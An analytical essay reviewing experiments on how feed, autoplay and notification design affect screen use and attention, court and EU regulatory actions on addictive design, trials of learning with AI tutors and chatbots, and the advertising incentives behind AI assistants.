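Researchers can now change a feed without the platform's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the researchers developed to reorder posts as they load. In a ten-day trial with 1,256 users of X, they used a language model to identify posts that were hostile to opponents or to democracy, and changed how prominently these appeared. They measured how participants felt about the other party, but a similar trial could demote posts that keep people scrolling and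 test participants' attention at the end.

### Recommendations in video apps

Recommendations don't always make people watch for longer. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes an app for watching YouTube videos. Participants used three versions of it for a week each: one with recommendations, one without, and one that let them switch between the two. They spent the most time on the version without recommendations, which the researchers had expected to take up the least.

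Without recommendations, participants started fewer videos but stayed longer on each one and spent more time overall. A critic worried about attention may consider fewer, longer viewings an improvement, even though total time went up. The result needs some caution because the experimental app probably replaced only a small part of participants' normal YouTube viewing on their phones, a median of 87 minutes a day.

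*WatchLens* (2026) found that sessions on a video site built for research were longer when the researchers made the recommendations beside each video similar to what the person was already watching. The home page always offered a random mixture from five categories. This result is the more familiar one, and it is compatible with the earlier result because that experiment removed recommendations instead of changing their content.

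Neither experiment tested endless scrolling, the feature critics blame most, by removing it alone from an app like TikTok. The idea that it affects viewing time is therefore still a reasonable guess based on autoplay, which also removes a stopping point.

### Notifications in batches

The trial that comes closest to measuring attention changed the timing of notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) recruited Android users in India, with an average age of 30. After an ordinary first week, an app spent two weeks either delivering each participant's notifications as usual, every hour or three times a day, or blocking them entirely. People could still open any app to look for messages. The analysis covered 237 people who had completed at least three quarters of the daily surveys.

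Participants who received notifications at 9am, 3pm and 9pm unlocked their phones about 37 times a day, compared with 57 in the control group. They also reported less inattention (d = −0.65), so the average person in that group felt more attentive than about 74% of the control group. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked each day whether they had felt distracted.

The other two groups, which received notifications either every hour or not at all, were no more attentive than the control group. Those who received none felt the least interrupted of all, so interruptions are probably not the whole problem. Fitz and colleagues suggest that worry about missing something important cancelled out the benefit of fewer interruptions. This is plausible, because people without notifications reported more anxiety.

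Chance is another plausible explanation for the three-a-day result. Each group had only about 60 people, and the researchers compared them on more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a larger trial might not reproduce the result.

Fitz and colleagues measured attention with questionnaires, including one for ADHD symptoms. Participants' expectations could have influenced their answers, as apparently happened in Castelo and colleagues' waiting group. However, participants who looked back several weeks after the trial did not report having noticed the benefits, which makes it less likely that their earlier answers simply reflected their expectations. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* acknowledges that the study collected no objective measures of learning.

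A more recent trial, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), recorded how 205 participants used their phones with notifications disabled. It measured daily experience through diaries, so it can't show how well people would have performed on an attention test either.

Batching delays a mother's text message as well as an alert telling the history student that a stranger has posted a video. The design argument is more about the second kind of notification. A trial that delayed only the alerts companies send to bring people back would test that argument better, and might avoid some of the anxiety.

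### Pauses, limits and self-control

Some apps add a delay instead of removing a feature. One sec shows a pop-up when someone tries to open an app they have chosen to use less. They have to wait a few seconds, often while taking a breath, and can then decide whether to continue. In a 2023 study of 280 users over six weeks, people decided not to continue 36% of the time.

They also tried to open the apps less often as the weeks went by. TIME reports a reduction of 57% from the two effects together. If people abandoned 36% of their attempts, they opened the app in the other 64%. To bring openings down to 43% of their earlier level, attempts themselves must have fallen by about a third:

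0.43 / 0.64 ≈ 0.67

The fall in attempts is weaker evidence than the abandoned openings, because it was measured by comparing people with their own earlier behaviour. People often install an app like this when their phone use feels out of hand, and that use might have fallen somewhat anyway. Everyone had also chosen to install the app, so a compulsory pause on TikTok would probably have a smaller effect. Riedel co-wrote the study, and the lead author, David Grüning, belongs to the app's team, according to one sec. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want an independent trial.

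Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to estimate how much use comes from poor self-control. They ran a randomised trial with about 2,000 American Android users, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid some participants to cut down for three weeks and gave some a tool for setting daily limits in advance.

The payments reduced use by 39%, and part of the reduction lasted after the money stopped. This suggests that use is partly a habit, in that using an app less today makes people want it less later. The optional limits reduced use by 16%. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to limit their future use, so the demand for limits suggests that people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

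Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used these results and a model of behaviour to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the trial gives it a firmer basis than a survey asking people whether they feel addicted.

The trial did not change any platform's design, so the 31% does not measure how much use design causes. People also overeat foods like potato chips, which involve no ranking algorithm, and some of the 37 minutes would remain on an app with no autoplay or endless feed. The estimate concerns how self-control affects use. It does not show that using social media weakens self-control, a question that matters to anyone worried about lasting harm.

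### From more use to less focus

Most of these trials found an effect on use, but only two had an outcome that could stand in for attention or learning.

| Change | Effect on use | Closest measure of attention or learning |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off on Netflix | 21 fewer minutes a day | None |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | About a fifth and a tenth less time | Political knowledge, with no significant change |
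| No recommendations in a YouTube app | More time, with longer on each video | None |
| Notifications three times a day | About 20 fewer unlocks a day | Self-reported inattention, which fell |
| Pause before an app opens | 57% fewer openings | None |

Evidence that a feature raises use does not show that it harms focus, though critics often draw that conclusion. Suppose TikTok stopped playing the next video automatically, and the history student's viewing fell from 60 minutes a day to 40. That would show that autoplay had kept her watching. To show that it had harmed her focus, researchers would first have to check that she hadn't moved the other 20 minutes to Instagram. They would then have to test her with the phone out of the room and find that she concentrated better than students who still had autoplay. None of these trials included that concentration test.

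Castelo and colleagues did give people an attention test, and their results allow a rough guess at what a feature trial might find. In the first two weeks, blocking mobile internet cut screen time by about 140 minutes a day more than in the waiting group, and the overall gain in attention was 0.23 standard deviations. If the gain were proportional to the time saved, a change that saved 21 minutes a day, like turning off autoplay on Netflix, would improve attention by:

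0.23 × 21 / 140 ≈ 0.035 standard deviations

A simple trial would need about 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Testing everyone beforehand would reduce the number, though probably not below the thousands. An academic trial with 76 people has almost no chance of detecting the effect, while a platform with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit enough people.

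The assumption that the benefit is proportional to minutes may well be wrong. In Castelo's trial, people who kept the block on for most of the two weeks gained hardly more than those who did not, which suggests that minutes are a poor guide. Twenty minutes of evening television may also matter much less than twenty minutes of clips during homework.

A feature could also harm focus without increasing use. In Fitz and colleagues' trial, people who received notifications three times a day unlocked their phones far less often than the control group, but were just as likely to say they had used them too much. If frequent checking, rather than total time, damages concentration, a company could halve the average user's screen time without reducing the damage. A feature that keeps someone watching a two-hour lecture increases use but gives her practice at concentrating. Time spent is therefore an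 unreliable substitute for an attention test, though it is much easier to measure.

### Verdicts and regulation

Courts and regulators have acted before those tests were done. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health struggles. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

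A jury in New Mexico had reached a separate verdict the day before. The judge in Los Angeles refused the companies a new trial in June, but both appealed in July, and thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) was therefore premature in declaring that the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children" was over.

Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they argued made her use the apps for longer and less intentionally. They had a legal reason to do this, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American companies from liability for what other people post. If a girl becomes depressed after watching hundreds of videos about dieting, her lawyers have to blame the way the app served them, even if the videos caused most of the harm. The companies argued throughout the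 trial that the case came too close to punishing them for content. Separating the effects of features from those of content is as hard for a jury as it is for a researcher, and a jury can't test how the same girl would have fared without autoplay.

The jury also decided only whether the companies' negligence had probably contributed to one person's harm, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as damage to her health. The verdict is weak evidence about the average user and no evidence about how long she or anyone else can concentrate.

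The European Union's cases work differently, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps against them. A company can break the law by assessing a risk carelessly, whether or not anyone has measured the harm. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had done this. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission says TikTok overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

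These are measures of use, like those in most of the feature trials. The Commission comes closest to addressing attention when it cites research indicating that constant new videos may put people into "autopilot mode" and reduce their self-control. It reviewed existing studies and TikTok's internal documents and interviewed experts, but reported no new tests of users. Much of the research on short videos and self-control is correlational, so the Commission's finding can't establish whether the videos reduce self-control.

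The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and change its recommendations. It considers the app's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The one sec study offers some evidence that a stronger pause would reduce use, at least among people who want one. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. The maximum would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

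In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the decision partly symbolic.

The Commission made another complaint against TikTok in November, again over harm to mental health. It concerned "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image receive more and more of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the complaint as part of a growing scrutiny of how platforms are built. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) reports that this was the fifth preliminary finding in the proceedings against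 TikTok, and that none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company.

Two proposed EU laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, may make such cases easier to bring. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, and the Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on it (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

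Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the Act would give people a switch to turn off addictive features. This is weaker than turning the features off by default, because it helps only people who find and use the switch. Even a default would probably have less effect than the Netflix trial suggests, since about half of the participants wanted autoplay back. If autoplay had also extended their viewing the most, most of the 21 minutes of viewing would return. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

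The Commission estimates that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of the time they lose. Lost time is a more modest reason to regulate than harm to people's minds, but the evidence for it is much better. The Netflix trial measured lost time directly, and the demand for limits in *Digital Addiction* suggests that people want to lose less of it. A government could reasonably restrict autoplay for that reason even if autoplay had no effect on attention.

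The appeals in Los Angeles won't settle the question about attention either. If a higher court decides that Section 230 protects YouTube, Kaley will lose her damages, but the ruling won't show how autoplay affects viewers. Whoever wins, finding that out will still require a trial that turns autoplay off for a few thousand people and tests how well they concentrate.

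## Experiments on learning and thinking with AI

An experiment on AI can measure how well people perform with the tool, how well they perform without it soon afterwards, or whether they have lost an ability they once had. News reports often treat a result on one of these as if it applied to all three. Most experiments so far end with a test taken within the hour.

### One model with two sets of instructions

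The best-known trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, in about fifty mathematics classes with nearly 1,000 pupils. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. The classes differed only in how pupils practised. Some used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, others used a tutor version of the same model that gave hints and withheld answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

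The scores come from Bastani and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Pupils with books and notes averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. After adjustment for earlier grades and other factors, pupils with the plain chatbot scored the equivalent of 42 in practice and 27 on the exam, while pupils with the tutor version scored the equivalent of 65 in practice and 32 on the exam. The widely quoted 17% loss on the exam is therefore about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations.

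Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and they had reason to ask because practice scores counted towards their grades. But GPT-4 gave the right answer only about half the time, so pupils might have done badly because they learned its mistakes. The researchers tested this by comparing exam problems according to how reliably GPT-4 had answered the matching practice problems. Where it had always been right, the estimated loss on the exam problem was still 3.5 points. This supports their view that copying caused most of the harm, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be zero. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which gives pupils less reason to check an answer before copying it.

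The experiment tests the effect of design, since the same model lowered exam scores with one set of instructions and not with the other. Engagement optimisation played no part, because the researchers built both versions, the sessions had a fixed length, and nobody earned money from pupils using the tool more. The result supports the broad claim that a maker's choices affect learning, but not Iacono's claim that the harm comes from companies competing for attention.

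It also doesn't show that the hints caused the difference in results, because only the tutor version received the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook.

Pupils misjudged how both versions affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Pupils' ratings would therefore have been a poor measure of either product's effect on learning.

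### Hints, answers and explanations

Later trials make it harder to say what a good tutor should do. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for the AI Hub for Education at Stanford University, includes many of them. In one, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some students immediately got the right answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer immediately scored higher on a later test, the opposite of what Bastani's trial suggests.

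The two results may be compatible. Cao's students received feedback on work they had submitted, so they had presumably tried the task before they saw the answer, while the Turkish pupils could ask for the answer before they had thought about the problem. Whether students try a problem before seeing the answer may therefore matter more than whether the chatbot ever reveals it, though two trials with different tasks, ages and models can't establish that. Walker and colleagues describe other trials in which making students attempt a task before they got AI help didn't significantly improve learning.

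Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the largest trial of an AI tutor in American schools and found little benefit. The 6,997 pupils, aged roughly 11 to 14, practised mathematics on a computer platform, with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, completed fewer questions, and did no better overall on a delayed test. Reading a hint takes time that a pupil could have spent on another problem, so a tool can displace practice even if it never does the pupil's work.

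AI tutoring has also helped students learn, sometimes more than good classroom teaching. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues report on a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard in autumn 2023. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class where students solved problems together with experienced teachers. They learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had built the tutor around the same teaching methods as the class.

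The trial covered only two lessons, and students took the tests soon after each. With the tutor, they could also work at their own pace, which a class can't offer. A well-made set of exercises without AI might have had the same advantage. Harvard University (2024) reports that the researchers recommend AI tutoring for a student's first substantial introduction to difficult material, leaving class time for harder problems. They did not test it as a replacement for a course.

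An eight-week trial in Sierra Leone was closer to ordinary schooling. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons with 1,423 pupils. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set and discussed the work in class. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The teachers' planning and the class discussions may have contributed as much as the chatbot.

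### Ordinary ChatGPT and an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from ordinary ChatGPT, which suggests that purpose-built tutors are not the only AI tools that can help students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without any help, and another about a week later.

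The students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Each test had only five multiple-choice questions, so the first gain amounts to about a third of a question. But only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If the others gained nothing, the gain among those who used it was about 0.4 standard deviations.

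Students with AI spent about as long on the assignment as the others, but they wrote less and read more. That helped on a test of facts about gene editing, but it might be bad for the history student, who was supposed to practise writing the summary herself.

How long students' gains lasted was also associated with how they used ChatGPT. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and their gains on the test lasted the week. About a third mainly had it write for them. Their first essays were better, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. The students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

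### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 adult programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. All of them were told to work as fast as they could, and then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The effect size was 0.74, so the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find errors.

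The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
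|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

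The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as programmers without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Time spent with the assistant doesn't explain the difference, because the slowest group learned the least. Two people who had the assistant write their code scored highest, apparently because they then made sure they understood it.

Each row covers only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little. The researchers also didn't assign the patterns at random, and a programmer who finds a new library confusing is more likely both to hand over the work to the AI and to fail a quiz on it. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign half of the AI users to ask for them.

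In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Online trials that only ask people not to use AI may have AI users in both groups.

### Summaries and essays

Reading an AI summary is closer to what the history student did on Tuesday than solving equations is. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links. Those who read summaries reported shallower knowledge, even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because people who open several pages have to decide what matters and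 fit it together, while a summary does that for them.

The participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 people rated it without knowing how the writers had done their research. The raters found the AI group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025). Their ratings matter because people who feel their own knowledge is shallow could be wrong.

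As PsyPost notes, the participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to read beyond a summary. Someone with a new diagnosis might ask many more questions. The experiments also measured only what people learned from one search, so they did not show that people who read AI summaries become worse at reading several sources when they have to.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), attracted far more attention, although it had far fewer participants. The researchers had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group and most coordinated in the group without tools. When asked to quote from the essay they had just written, 83% of the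 ChatGPT group (about 15 of 18 people) could not, compared with 11% (about two of 18) of each other group.

The second result is believable but not alarming, because people will struggle to quote a sentence they didn't write. The EEG result is easy to overinterpret. It describes people only while they use the tool, so it can't show damage. Someone whose chatbot is composing the essay has less to do, and their brain activity would probably differ from a writer's in the same way if a friend were dictating it.

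A fourth session was meant to test whether any effects carried over. People who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided got ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands than the unaided writers had. But only 18 of the 54 people took part, split between the two groups. The former ChatGPT users had also had less practice at writing such essays unaided, so a difference would be expected even if using ChatGPT had done them no harm.

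In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the paper's small sample, its EEG analysis, inconsistencies in its results and a lack of detail about its procedures. EEG produces a very large number of comparisons between electrodes and frequencies, so with few people some differences will appear by chance unless the analysis corrects for this carefully. The paper justifies a larger study but supports few conclusions on its own.

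### Giving up sooner

Someone who loses access to AI may do worse because she knows less, or because she doesn't try as hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tries to measure effort by counting how often people skipped problems. Besides the reading experiment, it reports two on fractions, in which participants worked through a series of problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems.

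In the first fractions experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was unfair to the AI group because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and almost anyone can solve three with GPT-5. The exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group, so the control group had probably lost many of its weakest members.

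The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone used AI. People who had used AI later scored 71%, against 77% for the others, and the effect size fell from 0.45 to 0.20. They also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference was no longer statistically significant. In the smaller reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final problems and the others skipped 1%. The evidence that AI lowers later scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

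Within the AI group of the second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and people who asked for hints solved 76%. Differences between the people could explain this gap just as well as the hints could, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. People who had the AI available and never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, who also worked without it. Since neither group used AI, that 12-point difference must come from the kind of person who ignores an AI when it is available.

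The researchers suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort begins to feel slow. This change could happen within ten minutes and wear off as quickly. Participants received the same payment however many problems they solved, and had just lost a tool that made the work easy, so skipping a fraction problem may have been a sensible decision. The researchers did not test whether people still skipped more problems the next day, which would be more worrying.

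### How typical these trials are

The Stanford repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June 2026, but only 52 of them, about 3%, met the reviewers' standard for strong causal evidence. Some of those 52 tested older tools that don't use generative AI, such as glasses that show teachers which pupils are stuck. The review includes 42 papers on tools for students. Most of the newer ones involved people beyond school age, and only five were set in American schools.

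Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use has consistent effects. Schwartz (2026) likewise reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that almost all the promising uses came with caveats. Bastani's trial is fairly typical of studies in which students could get finished answers, but across the whole set, more trials found no clear effect on unaided learning than found a clear harm, and several others found a gain.

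Earlier reviews of the field are far more positive but less reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses of research on AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws in them. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) also calls these large syntheses deeply flawed. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they pool many of the same studies. Any meta-analysis that counted work done with a chatbot as learning would also have rated Bastani's plain chatbot a success.

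Trial results also depend on what researchers tell students to do, so evidence from ordinary use is valuable even without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a platform for practising mathematics. Word problems are easier to enter into a chatbot than problems that involve a graph. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on word problems than on graph problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions that tested what they had retained, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get 70% right, that would mean about 64%.

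Comparing word problems with graph problems rules out causes that affected all mathematics equally, such as missed school. It doesn't rule out a decline in reading, which would also hurt students more on word problems than on graphs. Reading scores were falling in the same years. But poorer reading would not explain why students rushed only when unsupervised, so chatbots remain the more likely cause of at least part of the decline. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science, but the data can't show whether it is.

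### Skills that people already had

Most of these trials studied people who were learning something new, but to find a loss of capacity, researchers have to study people who already have a skill. The most discussed study of this kind is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The AI marked possible growths on the video image as the doctor examined the bowel, and was not a chatbot.

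The centres began using the AI for some examinations at the end of 2021. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Relying on the AI's marks may have made doctors search less carefully without them.

That is only one explanation, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. Examinations at the centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients examined without AI after the change may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same months would have helped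 rule out some of these explanations.

Even if AI was the cause, the decline may have been temporary. The doctors were still using AI for other patients, and a drop in vigilance could have disappeared within a few weeks if the centres had switched it off. Contractor and Reyes are right to call the results "consistent with deskilling", which leaves room for other causes. The study still matters because a missed adenoma can harm a patient whether or not the doctor's ability later recovers.

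### After weeks, months and years

Few experiments test people again after the first day.

| Trial | With the tool | Unaided, soon after | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, plain chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower | Not tested |
| Bastani, tutor version | Practice scores 127% higher | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear gain in speed | 50% on a quiz, against 67% | Not tested |
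| Second fractions experiment | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% | Not tested |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays about as good | Test scores 0.27 SD higher | About three quarters of the gain left after a week |
| Barcaui | 3.2 hours of preparation, against 5.8 | Not reported in the Stanford review | Lower test scores after 45 days |

An early trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), gave beginning programmers a tool that wrote code. A week later, without the tool, they did about as well as beginners who had never had it. However, in a study of 22 programmers, Gardella and colleagues found that unaided performance after a week had dropped more among those who first worked with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than among those who first worked with a human partner.

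Of these experiments, Barcaui's had the longest delay before testing. In it, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or ordinary materials, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group did worse, but they had also spent 45% less time preparing (3.2 hours), so they might have done just as badly after the same time with a textbook. Whether ChatGPT itself or the shorter preparation caused the lower scores may not matter much to students, since the main attraction of a chatbot is finishing early. But it does affect the remedy, because a chatbot that saved no time might do no harm.

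A poor score after 45 days shows only that the students remembered less about one topic. None of these trials tested whether students had become worse at learning a new topic without AI, which is what a lasting loss of capacity would mean. The philosophical paper *The calculator analogy* notes that chatbots are too new for long-term studies of their effects.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, without random assignment. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except those who had appeared on the rosters of major competitions. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, where AI is banned, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results. The paper suggests that strong programmers use AI to practise more,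 while weaker ones use it to avoid practice. But only people who are already good reach the contest, so this comparison would miss those whom AI had harmed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this gap is hard to close. Researchers can test a few hundred people without AI help but can't follow millions. AI companies can observe millions of conversations, but the transcripts show what users produced with the chatbot, not what they could have done alone.

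None of this work measures sustained attention. The Stanford reviewers sort outcomes into literacy, mathematics, science and technology, other academic subjects, and social and emotional measures, with no category for attention. None of the experiments described here used a task like the city-and-mountain one in the phone research. Skipped problems are the closest measure, but a person can concentrate well on a fraction problem and still decide that it isn't worth the effort. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks didn't test attention either.

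The experiments also leave out engagement, meaning how a chatbot's design affects how often people choose to use it. Researchers decided when people used a chatbot and usually took it away within two hours, and no experiment compared a version tuned to bring users back with one tuned to complete the task. The experiments can therefore show only how a chatbot affects people told to use it for a particular task, such as a set of fraction problems.

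## Whether AI products are built to hold attention

At home, people decide when to use a chatbot, and the product's design can influence that decision. The design argument applies unchanged to AI only if companies also build AI products to increase use. Meta has published a detailed account of doing so with its AI characters. The evidence on general assistants such as ChatGPT is more mixed.

### How assistants earn money

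A video platform funded by advertising earns more when people watch for longer. A chatbot subscriber pays the same however much she chats, and every answer uses computing power that the company must pay for. The company needs her to renew, but it has little financial reason to prolong a conversation. Some companies also charge software developers for each use of a model. That income rises with use, but the developers can see how much they are being charged.

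Before 2026, most ChatGPT users did not pay OpenAI for a subscription. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives a reported 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%. Early in 2026, OpenAI began showing ads on its free and cheapest plans in the United States. By October it had sold ads to more than 100,000 advertisers and was expanding to 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that after Cyber Monday, a busy online shopping day, ads were generating revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. The rate was $2 billion before the holidays and may fall again after them. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026.

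Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want more use, but so far a fairly weak one. Its $3 billion a year in advertising revenue comes to $2.50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, while a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. One new subscriber brings in about as much as the advertising from 96 average users. Most advertisers now bid for clicks or for results such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). An hour's conversation about the Ottoman Empire may therefore earn almost nothing, while a two-minute question about running shoes could earn something. At present, advertising gives OpenAI more reason to attract people who are about to buy something than to lengthen their sessions.

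Anthropic has said that its assistant, Claude, will carry no ads, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. That removes one incentive to hold users' attention, but any company that sells subscriptions still needs people to renew them.

### What OpenAI says it optimises

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced its advertising plans, promised not to optimise for time spent but made no such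 promise about return visits.

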